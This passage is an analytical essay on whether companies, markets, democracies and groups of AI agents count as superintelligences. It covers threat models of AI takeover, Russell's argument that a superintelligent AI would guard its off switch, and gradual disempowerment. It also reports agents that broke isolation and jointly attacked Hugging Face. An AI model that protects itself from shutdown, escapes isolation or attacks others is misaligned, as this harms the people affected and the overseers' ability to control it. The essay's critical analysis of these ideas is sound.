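A company's mission statement is evidence of a goal, but not proof. Stross thinks all companies share an unstated goal of generating revenue, whether they say they exist to brew beer or sell life insurance. If they don't generate revenue, they go bust or a bigger company buys them.

Surviving companies would have revenue even if none of them pursued it, because companies without revenue disappear. Companies' ability to find new ways to reach the same end is better evidence that they have a goal. Nintendo began by making playing cards in 1889, and later turned to toys and then to video games. Knowing how it made playing cards would not lead us to predict a games console, but the change is much less surprising if the company was trying to stay profitable. In this respect Nintendo is more like William James's Romeo, who finds a way around a wall to reach Juliet,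 than like his iron filings, which stay pressed against a card that separates them from a magnet.

The March of Dimes, an American charity founded in 1938 to fight polio, is a harder case. An effective vaccine arrived in 1955, and in 1958, with its stated goal largely achieved, the charity turned to birth defects. One could say that its leaders gave it a new target while its offices and volunteers went on working, which is what Flint means by retargetable, or that its real goal had been to keep going. Either way, we can predict its behaviour better from a goal than from a simple mechanism.

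A sceptic could reply that these are just the goals of whoever is in charge. Hillis disagrees. He had already described governments and corporations in *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015) as "ambitious semi-autonomous constructions", and in the later talk he says that founders, shareholders, employees and customers all influence a corporation but none of them controls it. He relies on a law that the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proposed in the 1950s. In a simple version, where any one response leads to different outcomes in different situations:

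fewest possible outcomes = number of situations / number of responses

A manager with 10 possible responses to 1,000 situations can therefore narrow the results to 100 at best. The law helps explain why a chief executive does not choose much of what a large company does on an ordinary day. Hillis goes further and concludes that no individual can control anything as complicated as a large corporation. This is too strong, because an owner may care about only a few broad outcomes, and a court can close a company with a single order.

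### Markets, democracies and religions

The other systems on Weyl's list differ from companies and from one another. A market does badly on the test of being a single system, because buyers want low prices and sellers want high ones, and either side may gain from the other's misfortune. It also has no obvious goal, since prices settle where supply meets demand without anyone needing to aim for them.

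Prices can rise and fall in cycles, as clover does. In the 1920s, economists noticed that pork prices followed cycles of a few years. Farmers bred more pigs when prices were high, but by the time those pigs reached the market, there were too many and the price fell. A delayed response causes both cycles, so assuming a goal helps explain pork prices no more than it helped explain soil nitrogen.

Markets are nevertheless very good at combining information. In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of a tin shortage. The price rises, and people all over the world use less tin without knowing why it is scarce. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi see markets and bureaucracies as ways of turning an unmanageable amount of detail into something people can act on, such as a price or a category on a form. With Alison Gopnik and James Evans, they argued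 in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025) that today's AI models are systems of the same kind. In their view, such a model is a tool for using information that other people have gathered, and it is a mistake to think of it as an independent mind.

Weyl would probably like the comparison between AI and social institutions, but it makes his use of the word "superintelligence" harder to defend. If a market resembles a language model because neither is a mind, the resemblance is no reason to call the market a superintelligence.

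Democracies have clearer goals than markets, since governments publish programmes, and an election can replace the programme while the civil service goes on working. But a majority may not have consistent preferences. Suppose three voters rank three policies in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation requires a ranking from best to worst, and this electorate doesn't have one. If its government pursues a steady goal, the consistency has to come from its parties and institutions.

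The word "religions" covers very different kinds of systems. The Catholic Church has a head, written doctrine and centuries of records, so it might pass the tests about as well as a company does. Hinduism has no central authority, so in this respect it is more like a language than an organisation.

### How organisations learn

Weyl's best evidence for learning comes from Japanese factories after the Second World War. Under a system called Kaizen, workers received selected information about the wider production process and their part in it, and they then became better at improving each step. "You can't educate every line worker about everything that goes into making your car", he said, so somebody has to guess which information matters most.

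This is learning in the sense used for clover, and a new procedure can outlast the worker who suggested it. It is also far more flexible than anything a pasture can do. A car company that needs to know about batteries can hire a chemist next month, while ryegrass can't copy the cyanide defence of the clover beside it.

Organisations can also forget. In the discussion of Hillis's talk, the historian Peter Galison pointed out that AT&T's research laboratories are nothing like they were in the 1950s and 1960s.

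Writing makes much of this learning possible. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) describe a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system without understanding its role in the wider economy, and they write that "the system was functionally more intelligent than he was". The system kept track of more grain than he could have remembered, but he could bargain, tell a story and suspect a colleague of stealing, and the accounts could not. His ignorance of the system's purpose shows that he didn't design it alone, but it is very little evidence about which was more intelligent.

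### A thousand chess players against an engine

AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI safety to newcomers, says that companies can do mental work far beyond any one person if the work splits into many human-sized pieces. A company can design every part of a smartphone, for example. But no number of people working together will ever write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second a move. The site adds that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded.

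Chess shows how much numbers can help, and where they stop helping. Imagine 1,000 competent club players who vote on every move against a far stronger engine. Suppose they make 40 moves in a game, and each time they choose between one good move and one bad one. In 35 of the positions, each player has a 55% chance of choosing the good move. The other five positions are traps in which the bad move looks more natural, and each player has only a 45% chance. On average, a single player would find

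35 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.45 = 21.5 good moves

If the 1,000 players choose independently, the good move gets about 550 votes in an ordinary position. The typical variation around that number is

√(1,000 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 16 votes

The bad move wins only if the vote falls short by more than three times this amount, so the group plays the good move about 99.9% of the time. In a trap, the good move gets only about 450 votes, and by the same reasoning the group plays the bad move about 99.9% of the time. It therefore plays 35 good moves and five bad ones in almost every game.

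This is much better than 21.5, but the group would still have no realistic chance against a strong engine, which may need only one serious mistake to win. Adding voters would make the group even more certain to fall into the traps. The silent groups of people moving the T-shaped load had a similar problem.

Chess ratings give a rough idea of the gap. The expected score against an opponent rated *D* points higher is

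1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Club players might be rated about 1,800 and the best engines about 3,500, although the two scales don't match exactly because people and engines rarely play in the same events. Even if voting raised the group's rating by a generous 500 points, to the level of a master, the group would still be 1,200 points behind. Its expected score would be about 0.001 per game, or one draw in 500 games.

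A simple vote is a crude way to organise 1,000 people. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. They had a day to decide, and they used it to read analysis by strong young players and argue on a forum. Kasparov won, but it took him 62 moves. Better organisation can lift a group well above its typical member when there is time to talk, but one second a move is too short for that.

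The thousand players could also buy a copy of the engine and play whatever it recommends, as a real company would. On Hillis's view of companies as hybrids, the engine's strength at chess would then belong to the company. But that strength would come from the software, and the thousand members would have contributed little more than the purchase.

### What one person can do alone

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, would object to the contrast between Einstein and the ten thousand physicists. In *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his Antikythera book *What Is Intelligence?*, he writes that "humanity is already collectively superintelligent", while individual humans are "only smart-ish". He cites a study in which most people couldn't draw where a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain go, even if they cycled often. He says our achievements are all collective, even though we feel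 like brilliant inventors.

Einstein's was too, to a considerable extent. He needed a kind of geometry that Bernhard Riemann and others had developed, and his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him learn it. He also didn't have to grow his own food. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), says he could not have derived general relativity if he had spent his days farming, hunting or gathering.

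All this is true, but Einstein's colleagues had the same geometry and food, so it doesn't show that they could have replaced him. It does show that "one human" is a vague baseline. Nearly any company will outperform a person without education, books or tools at nearly anything. If we let the person keep them, we are partly measuring the rest of humanity on both sides. Agüera y Arcas's claim about humanity holds when the baseline is a person without these things, but under Bostrom's definition, a collective has to outperform humanity to count as a collective superintelligence.

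Genewein and colleagues deal with this by requiring an artificial superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As a guide, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. For 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 person-years of work. The system must reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

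They also allow the experts only the technology of 2010. Otherwise, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer, much as the chess players could buy an engine.

No company can pass this test, because the comparison is with the best that a large group of people could hypothetically achieve, which already includes anything a company could do. Although the same report defines superintelligence carefully, it later describes human intelligence as combining into "superintelligent social and organizational entities", which must mean superintelligent by some lower standard.

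### Superintelligence from many AI agents

Groups of AI agents could in principle do more than companies can. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most mental tasks, might first appear in a group of agents. No agent would have general ability alone, but their skills would complement one another. The paper calls this the patchwork AGI hypothesis and criticizes safety researchers for mostly assuming that AGI will be a single system.

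Genewein and colleagues start with agents that are already at human level and ask how a large group of them might become superintelligent. They suggest that such agents might form fully automated corporations, which could be group agents in List and Pettit's sense, or might trade with one another in markets. These groups would have some advantages over human ones. An organisation could copy an agent along with its memories, and its head could, in a fairly literal sense, talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of managers.

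According to the report, human groups do better than individuals mainly because their members can work in parallel and because specialists can do things together that similar people cannot. Copies of one AI model can also work in parallel, but the researchers say it is an open question whether they gain anything more from working together.

Statistics gives one reason for doubt. Suppose *n* agents each estimate some quantity and we take the average. If their errors are correlated to a degree *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the average is only as accurate as one from this many independent agents:

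*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of just 0.1, the answer is about 10 for 1,000 agents and still about 10 for a million. Copies of one model are likely to share many of their mistakes, so a huge group of them may be much less useful than its size suggests, at least for this kind of task. They would do far better at a search, such as looking for bugs in different parts of a program, where each agent adds something even if they all think alike.

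Evans and colleagues are more optimistic about groups. They think intelligence has always been social, and that earlier leaps came from new forms of cooperation, such as language and writing, rather than from better individual brains. They see social intelligence even within single AI models. Some models write out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers report that this text often reads like a debate between people who question and correct one another. When the researchers encouraged this style, the models became more accurate on hard problems.

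That result may not be strong evidence about groups. A person who argues with herself before making a decision often decides better, and she is still one person. The models' results show that debate is a useful way to reason, but they don't establish how many reasoners it needs.

Their paper has the same difficulty as Kelly's argument. It says intelligence isn't a single quantity that must be clearly below or above the human level, yet it ranks the grain accounts above the scribe.

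On the remaining tests, a group of AI agents looks more like a company than a pasture. Someone usually gives the group a goal in written instructions, and changing the instructions changes the goal. Most current models don't change after training, so a group learns mainly by leaving notes and results for other agents to read, as a company does with its files. If developers later train a model on that experience, every new copy benefits, whereas a company can't pass on experience to all its staff in this way.

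It can be hard to say where a group of AI agents ends. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies economies of AI agents by whether people designed them or they arose spontaneously, and by how freely they trade with the outside world. At one extreme, the agents in a spontaneous economy with no barriers are taking part in the human economy. Asking whether that system is superintelligent would be much like asking whether the world market is.

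### Whether 1,200 agents were one system

Ajeya Cotra worked on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined one attack on the AI company Hugging Face. It is natural to talk about such a group as if it were a single attacker.

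Exchanging messages alone doesn't make these AI agents a single system, just as airborne signals don't make sagebrush and wild tobacco one plant. Shared fate doesn't unite them either, since shutting down one agent need not stop the others. Nobody designed them to work as a unit, which is what unifies most companies and data centres.

The goal test gives a more useful answer. We can predict the behaviour of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack much better by assuming a common aim than by assuming that hundreds of separate attackers happened to choose the same target. If we assume the other 500 shared that aim, we wrongly predict that they joined too. So it is reasonable to call the 700 one system for as long as they cooperated, just as a crowd pushing a bus out of the mud is one system until the bus moves. The case for calling them a more lasting system would be stronger if they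 had divided the work and reorganised it when some dropped out.

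## Judging whether the label is useful

"Poisonous" is a useful label because anyone who learns that a mushroom is poisonous knows not to eat it. "Superintelligent" is useful in the same way if we can correctly infer other things about whatever it describes. People who warn of catastrophe from AI usually want to infer that a superintelligent system can solve unfamiliar problems in any field, foresee and counter opposition, improve its own abilities, and gain enough power that nobody could stop it.

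### What follows from the label

The inference about opposition matters most when someone suggests switching off a dangerous machine. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replies that a superintelligent entity would already have thought of the off switch and taken steps to protect itself. He says it wouldn't need a wish to stay alive, because it would know that it couldn't achieve its objective once it was switched off.

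| Inference | Field of clover | Large company | Hypothetical superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves unfamiliar problems in any field | No | Partly; it can hire experts, but on some problems it does no better than its best employee | Yes, almost by definition |
| Foresees and counters opposition | No; its leaves become less palatable only after caterpillars attack | Partly; it has lawyers and lobbyists, but so do its opponents | Probably, if it has goals that its opponents would frustrate |
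| Improves its own abilities | Only through selection, over generations | Partly; it can train staff and buy software, but can't redesign its employees' brains | Probably, since designing AI is a cognitive task, but nobody knows how fast or how far |
| Gains decisive power | No | Rarely; governments and rivals restrain it | Possibly; this depends on its goals, its lead over rivals and what it can control |

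Even for the AI, Bostrom's definition implies only the ability to solve problems. A system has no reason to resist opposition unless it has a goal, and it can't gain power without some means of acting on the world.

The company falls between the clover and the AI in every row. It does best at work that can be split into parts, such as designing a smartphone, and is much less impressive at chess.

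Robert Miles, in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*, uses a simple model to show how slowly a group improves as it grows. Each member suggests an idea, and the group uses the best one. If the quality of one person's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20, then the best of 10 ideas averages about 131, the best of 100 about 150 and the best of 1,000 about 165. Miles gives about 125 and 135 for the two larger groups, which would fit a standard deviation nearer 10. On either set of figures, going from one person to 100 improves the best idea much more than adding the next 900.

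Miles thinks the model overestimates companies, because people tend to have similar ideas and because somebody has to recognise the best one. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that an expert commentator took for a mistake. A committee of Go experts would probably have rejected the move, but it turned out to be one of the most important of the game.

Miles also separates throughput, the amount of work a system finishes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to respond. Posting a disk full of data has high throughput, but nothing arrives for days. Companies also have high throughput but respond slowly, and he thinks their slowness is a large part of why governments can control them. An AI might do more work than a company and react faster than a person.

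### "We have always lived with superintelligences"

Some writers play down fears of an AI takeover by pointing to large systems that already exist. Crooked Timber's *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023) calls language models "another vast inhuman engine of information processing", like markets and bureaucracies, and denies that the models are slaves who will rise up against us. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* faults stories of AIs that remake the galaxy to produce paperclips for missing "how much of the weirdness is already here". Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, considers the risk of a robot takeover very small and says that we already share the planet with companies, which he regards as intelligent beings.

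It is a short step from remarks like these to the following argument:

1. Companies and states are superintelligences.
2. We have lived with them for centuries and survived.
3. So people can live with superintelligences.
4. So a superintelligent AI would bring no new danger.

Step 1 uses "superintelligence" to mean anything that outperforms one person at some important tasks, while step 4 uses it to mean something that greatly outperforms people at nearly everything. Step 3 seems to connect the two only because it doesn't specify which meaning it uses. Living with the first kind doesn't show that the second kind is safe, just as living with small explosions in car engines doesn't show that bombs are safe.

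If we keep Bostrom's meaning throughout, step 1 is false, because companies and states fall well short of it. If we keep the looser meaning, which Weyl also uses, the conclusion covers only AI systems about as capable as a company.

The argument does have some evidence behind it, because societies have long experience of restraining organisations more capable than any individual. Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law* that the law has dealt for centuries with harm from companies and governments, and describes its record as, "to put it diplomatically, mixed". Such harm has raised questions such as how careful a "reasonable corporation" should be and whether a government can have a "guilty mind".

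Much of this practice depends on the organisation having people inside it. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, rejects the analogy between companies and AI because we can ultimately trace a company's decisions to human agents and shareholders. A court can send a director to prison. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* adds that an executive who had a rival assassinated would take a large personal risk for a benefit that went partly to the company. Even the people in a tobacco company would object to a plan that killed everyone, including them. An AI with no human members would not face this internal opposition.

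### "Companies already escape control"

The opposite argument starts from the same examples. In an NZ Herald interview, Russell describes the fossil fuel industry as an AI system with human components. He says we gave it the fixed objective of maximising profit, and it has outwitted everyone else because it is "a sort of a superintelligent entity". If a superintelligence has already escaped control, we might expect a superintelligent AI to do the same.

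This argument changes the meaning of "escape control" as well as "superintelligent". The fossil fuel industry has escaped control in the sense that governments have found it difficult and expensive to restrain. With AI, people fear that nobody could restrain it at all. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with Russell's own view of what happens when people try to switch off a superintelligence. The industry has lobbied and spread doubt about climate science to counter its opponents, but it also owes much of its success to people wanting cheap fuel.

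The industry is still good evidence that an organisation with a narrow objective can do great harm without malice, and continue long after people notice. It may also be a warning about AI. Companies ought to be easier to control than AI, because the people in them share most of our needs and values, yet we have controlled them only inconsistently. But we can't infer from this how likely an AI is to escape control. The behaviour of AI systems, such as in the 2026 attack in which about 700 AI agents took part, is more direct evidence.

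### Power without intelligence

Cyanobacteria changed the Earth more than any company has. These microbes use sunlight to split water, releasing oxygen as waste. For a long time, iron in the sea and volcanic gases used up the oxygen, but about 2.4 billion years ago it began to accumulate in the air. Oxygen was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive, but it let other organisms get roughly fifteen times as much usable energy from sugar as fermentation does. Large animals probably couldn't exist without it.

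No bacterium planned any of this, so having enormous power doesn't show that something is intelligent. Intelligence doesn't guarantee power either, since a brilliant person can be locked in a cell.

The difference matters to anyone trying to prevent harm. Someone who wants to limit an unintelligent process can measure what it consumes and releases, then interfere at a convenient point. The process won't discover the plan and prepare for it. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, but they can't learn that chemists are developing a new drug and get ready for it. An intelligent opponent could, so a defence that worked in every test might fail when it was needed.

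### Harm that no single agent plans

Some accounts of catastrophe from AI don't require a single superintelligent agent. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still gets to the restaurant.

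His main example of a dangerous process is the "Production Web". Companies adopt software that does managers' jobs, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. People like the cheap goods at first, but eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and oxygen.

Critch tells several versions of this story. Managers lose their jobs first in one version and engineers in another, and the banks either fail to keep up or automate too. The versions all end the same way because competition favours whoever produces faster.

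Some invented numbers show why stopping individual companies would achieve little. Suppose automated companies make up 1% of the economy and grow by 20% a year, while the rest grows by 3%. The ratio of automated to other companies then rises by a factor of 1.2/1.03 each year, and the automated companies reach half the economy after

ln 99 / ln(1.2/1.03) ≈ 30 years

If half of the original automated companies shut down at the start, the remaining ones still reach that point after about 35 years. Slowing all automated companies to 10% growth would delay it to about 70 years. Critch recommends making individual AI systems safe, but he thinks reducing the competitive pressure is probably also necessary. In a comment on the post, tkgilbert adds that market structure and roles such as producer and consumer explain these processes better than the behaviour of particular firms does.

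Critch avoids calling the process an agent because he thinks this would "introduce more confusion than it's worth". He also doesn't think all such processes are bad. For example, he supports a proposal for organisations to compete at providing good regulation of AI.

Competition alone doesn't explain why fully automated companies would stop serving their owners, who need oxygen like everyone else. A company can be both efficient and obedient. For companies to stop serving their owners, either their objectives have to drift away from what the owners want, as in Critch's story, or the owners have to be unable to agree on limits, as often happens with pollution. The story describes how this could happen but isn't evidence that it will.

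*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a fuller explanation of why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. This is partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. But according to the paper, it matters more that these systems can't work without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even dictators have some reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content.

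Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and can ignore them more easily. If AI did most of the work, paid most of the tax and ran the police, every government could be in that position. Governments might tax AI companies and support everyone else, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. This could happen without any AI seizing power, even if each one did exactly what its users asked.

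*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, with no single agent causing a defining event.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the argument that we have always lived with superintelligences has a further problem. We may have survived companies and states because they depended on us, and our experience with them can't show what would happen if they no longer did.

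In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes things worse, and describe a society that slides towards disaster with hardly any organised opposition. He compares people's expectations of AI to a bank run, in which a false belief that a bank will fail makes it fail. Fear of what AI might do could cause strikes, bans or violent conflict long before the feared event, and these could slow or reverse the process.

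Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that automated security forces could stop protests early. But those forces would have to exist before the protests began. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth, unnoticed decline seem unlikely, though it doesn't show that the opposition would win.

### Bridle's case for a wider word

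In *Ways of Being* (2022), the English artist James Bridle gives one of the better defences of using "intelligence" broadly. Popova's essay about the book, also titled *Ways of Being* (2023), quotes Bridle's reply to the charge that a wider definition would make the word meaningless. Bridle argues that defining intelligence as what humans do is "the narrowest way we could possibly think about it", and that a wider definition would enlarge the idea. Bridle sees intelligence as something organisms do with their whole bodies and in their relationships with others. An octopus, for instance, does some of its thinking outside its head.

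Bridle is right that a broad word can still be informative. "Alive" covers both bacteria and whales, and we learn from it that a thing takes in energy and descends from other living things. But the word is informative because it excludes rocks and rivers. If, as Bridle also writes, "Everything is intelligent", then "intelligent" excludes nothing. Bridle also describes intelligence as something to recognise and not to test, but without a test nobody could discover that they had recognised it by mistake.

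Bridle also wants the wider use of "intelligence" to encourage care for other living things. Many people would support that aim, but care doesn't depend on intelligence. We take more care of a newborn baby than of a chess program, although the program is much better at solving problems.

The practical benefits are a stronger argument. Ant colony optimisation, which the computer scientist Marco Dorigo introduced in the early 1990s, finds short delivery routes by imitating how ants reinforce scent trails. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Slime mould versus the people*, computer scientists have used an algorithm based on slime mould to map dark matter, and slime mould has inspired designs for robots and cities. To get these results, researchers needed a precise description of the mechanism, which the word "intelligent" doesn't provide. The word may still have helped, since a biologist who thinks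 of a mould as a problem-solver is perhaps more likely to test whether it can solve a maze.

Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, claims a similar benefit for a wider use of "artificial intelligence". Like Farrell and Shalizi, he stresses that markets and bureaucracies simplify the world to process it. Machines do the same, so he uses past experience with markets and bureaucracies to make predictions about machines. The grouping is useful because its members share this specific feature. For example, we can expect any of them, even a very stupid bureaucracy, to overlook whatever its inputs leave out.

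### Slime mould as a flattering comparison

In her Engelsberg Ideas essay, Eliane Glaser thinks admiration for natural intelligence can serve powerful companies. She quotes Alex Komoroske, a former Google manager, who wrote that "Google is basically a slime mold". A slime mould has no boss, so the comparison suggests that power in the company comes from below. Glaser suspects that this image helps hide a monopoly. The comparison also makes the technology look as if it grew on its own, although executives and engineers decided what to build and who would profit.

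Comparisons to slime mould aren't always flattering. Komoroske has also used the comparison to explain why large organisations find it so hard to coordinate, and Markowitz uses it to criticise the AI industry. If both admirers and critics of a company can use it, we probably learn little about the company from the comparison alone.

Glaser's essay also includes a factual objection from David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. He says language models are "the opposite of the slime mould story", because their developers trained them on vast amounts of existing human knowledge. A slime mould does something surprising with almost no knowledge. Calling both intelligent hides this difference, which is one of the first things we would want to know when predicting what either would do in an unfamiliar situation.

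### Narrower terms

People who call ecosystems, markets or companies superintelligent have often noticed something true, and there is usually a more precise name for it. "Social technology", for example, describes markets and bureaucracies without implying that they have minds. "Structural risk" is Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's term for danger that comes from the situation agents are in, as when two nuclear powers distrust each other. Each of the narrower terms in the table supports at least one definite expectation.

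| Observation | Narrower term | What it lets us expect |
|---|---|---|
| A group solves problems that its members can't solve alone | Collective intelligence | Its advantage will depend on the task and on how members share information |
| Soil nitrogen in a pasture settles down after a disturbance | Homeostasis | It will recover from moderate disturbances, but not necessarily from extreme ones |
| Cyanobacteria changed the air, and clover enriches the soil | Ecosystem engineering | Other species will gain or lose as their surroundings change |
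| Markets and bureaucracies handle more information than any person could | Social technology | They will miss whatever prices and forms leave out |
| A company launches a product that most of its directors would have held back | Group agency | Its decision procedure will help to predict what it does |
| Two distrustful countries each threaten automatic retaliation | Structural risk | A false alarm could start a war that neither side wants |
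| Companies automate because their competitors do | Robust agent-agnostic process | Stopping one company will change little |
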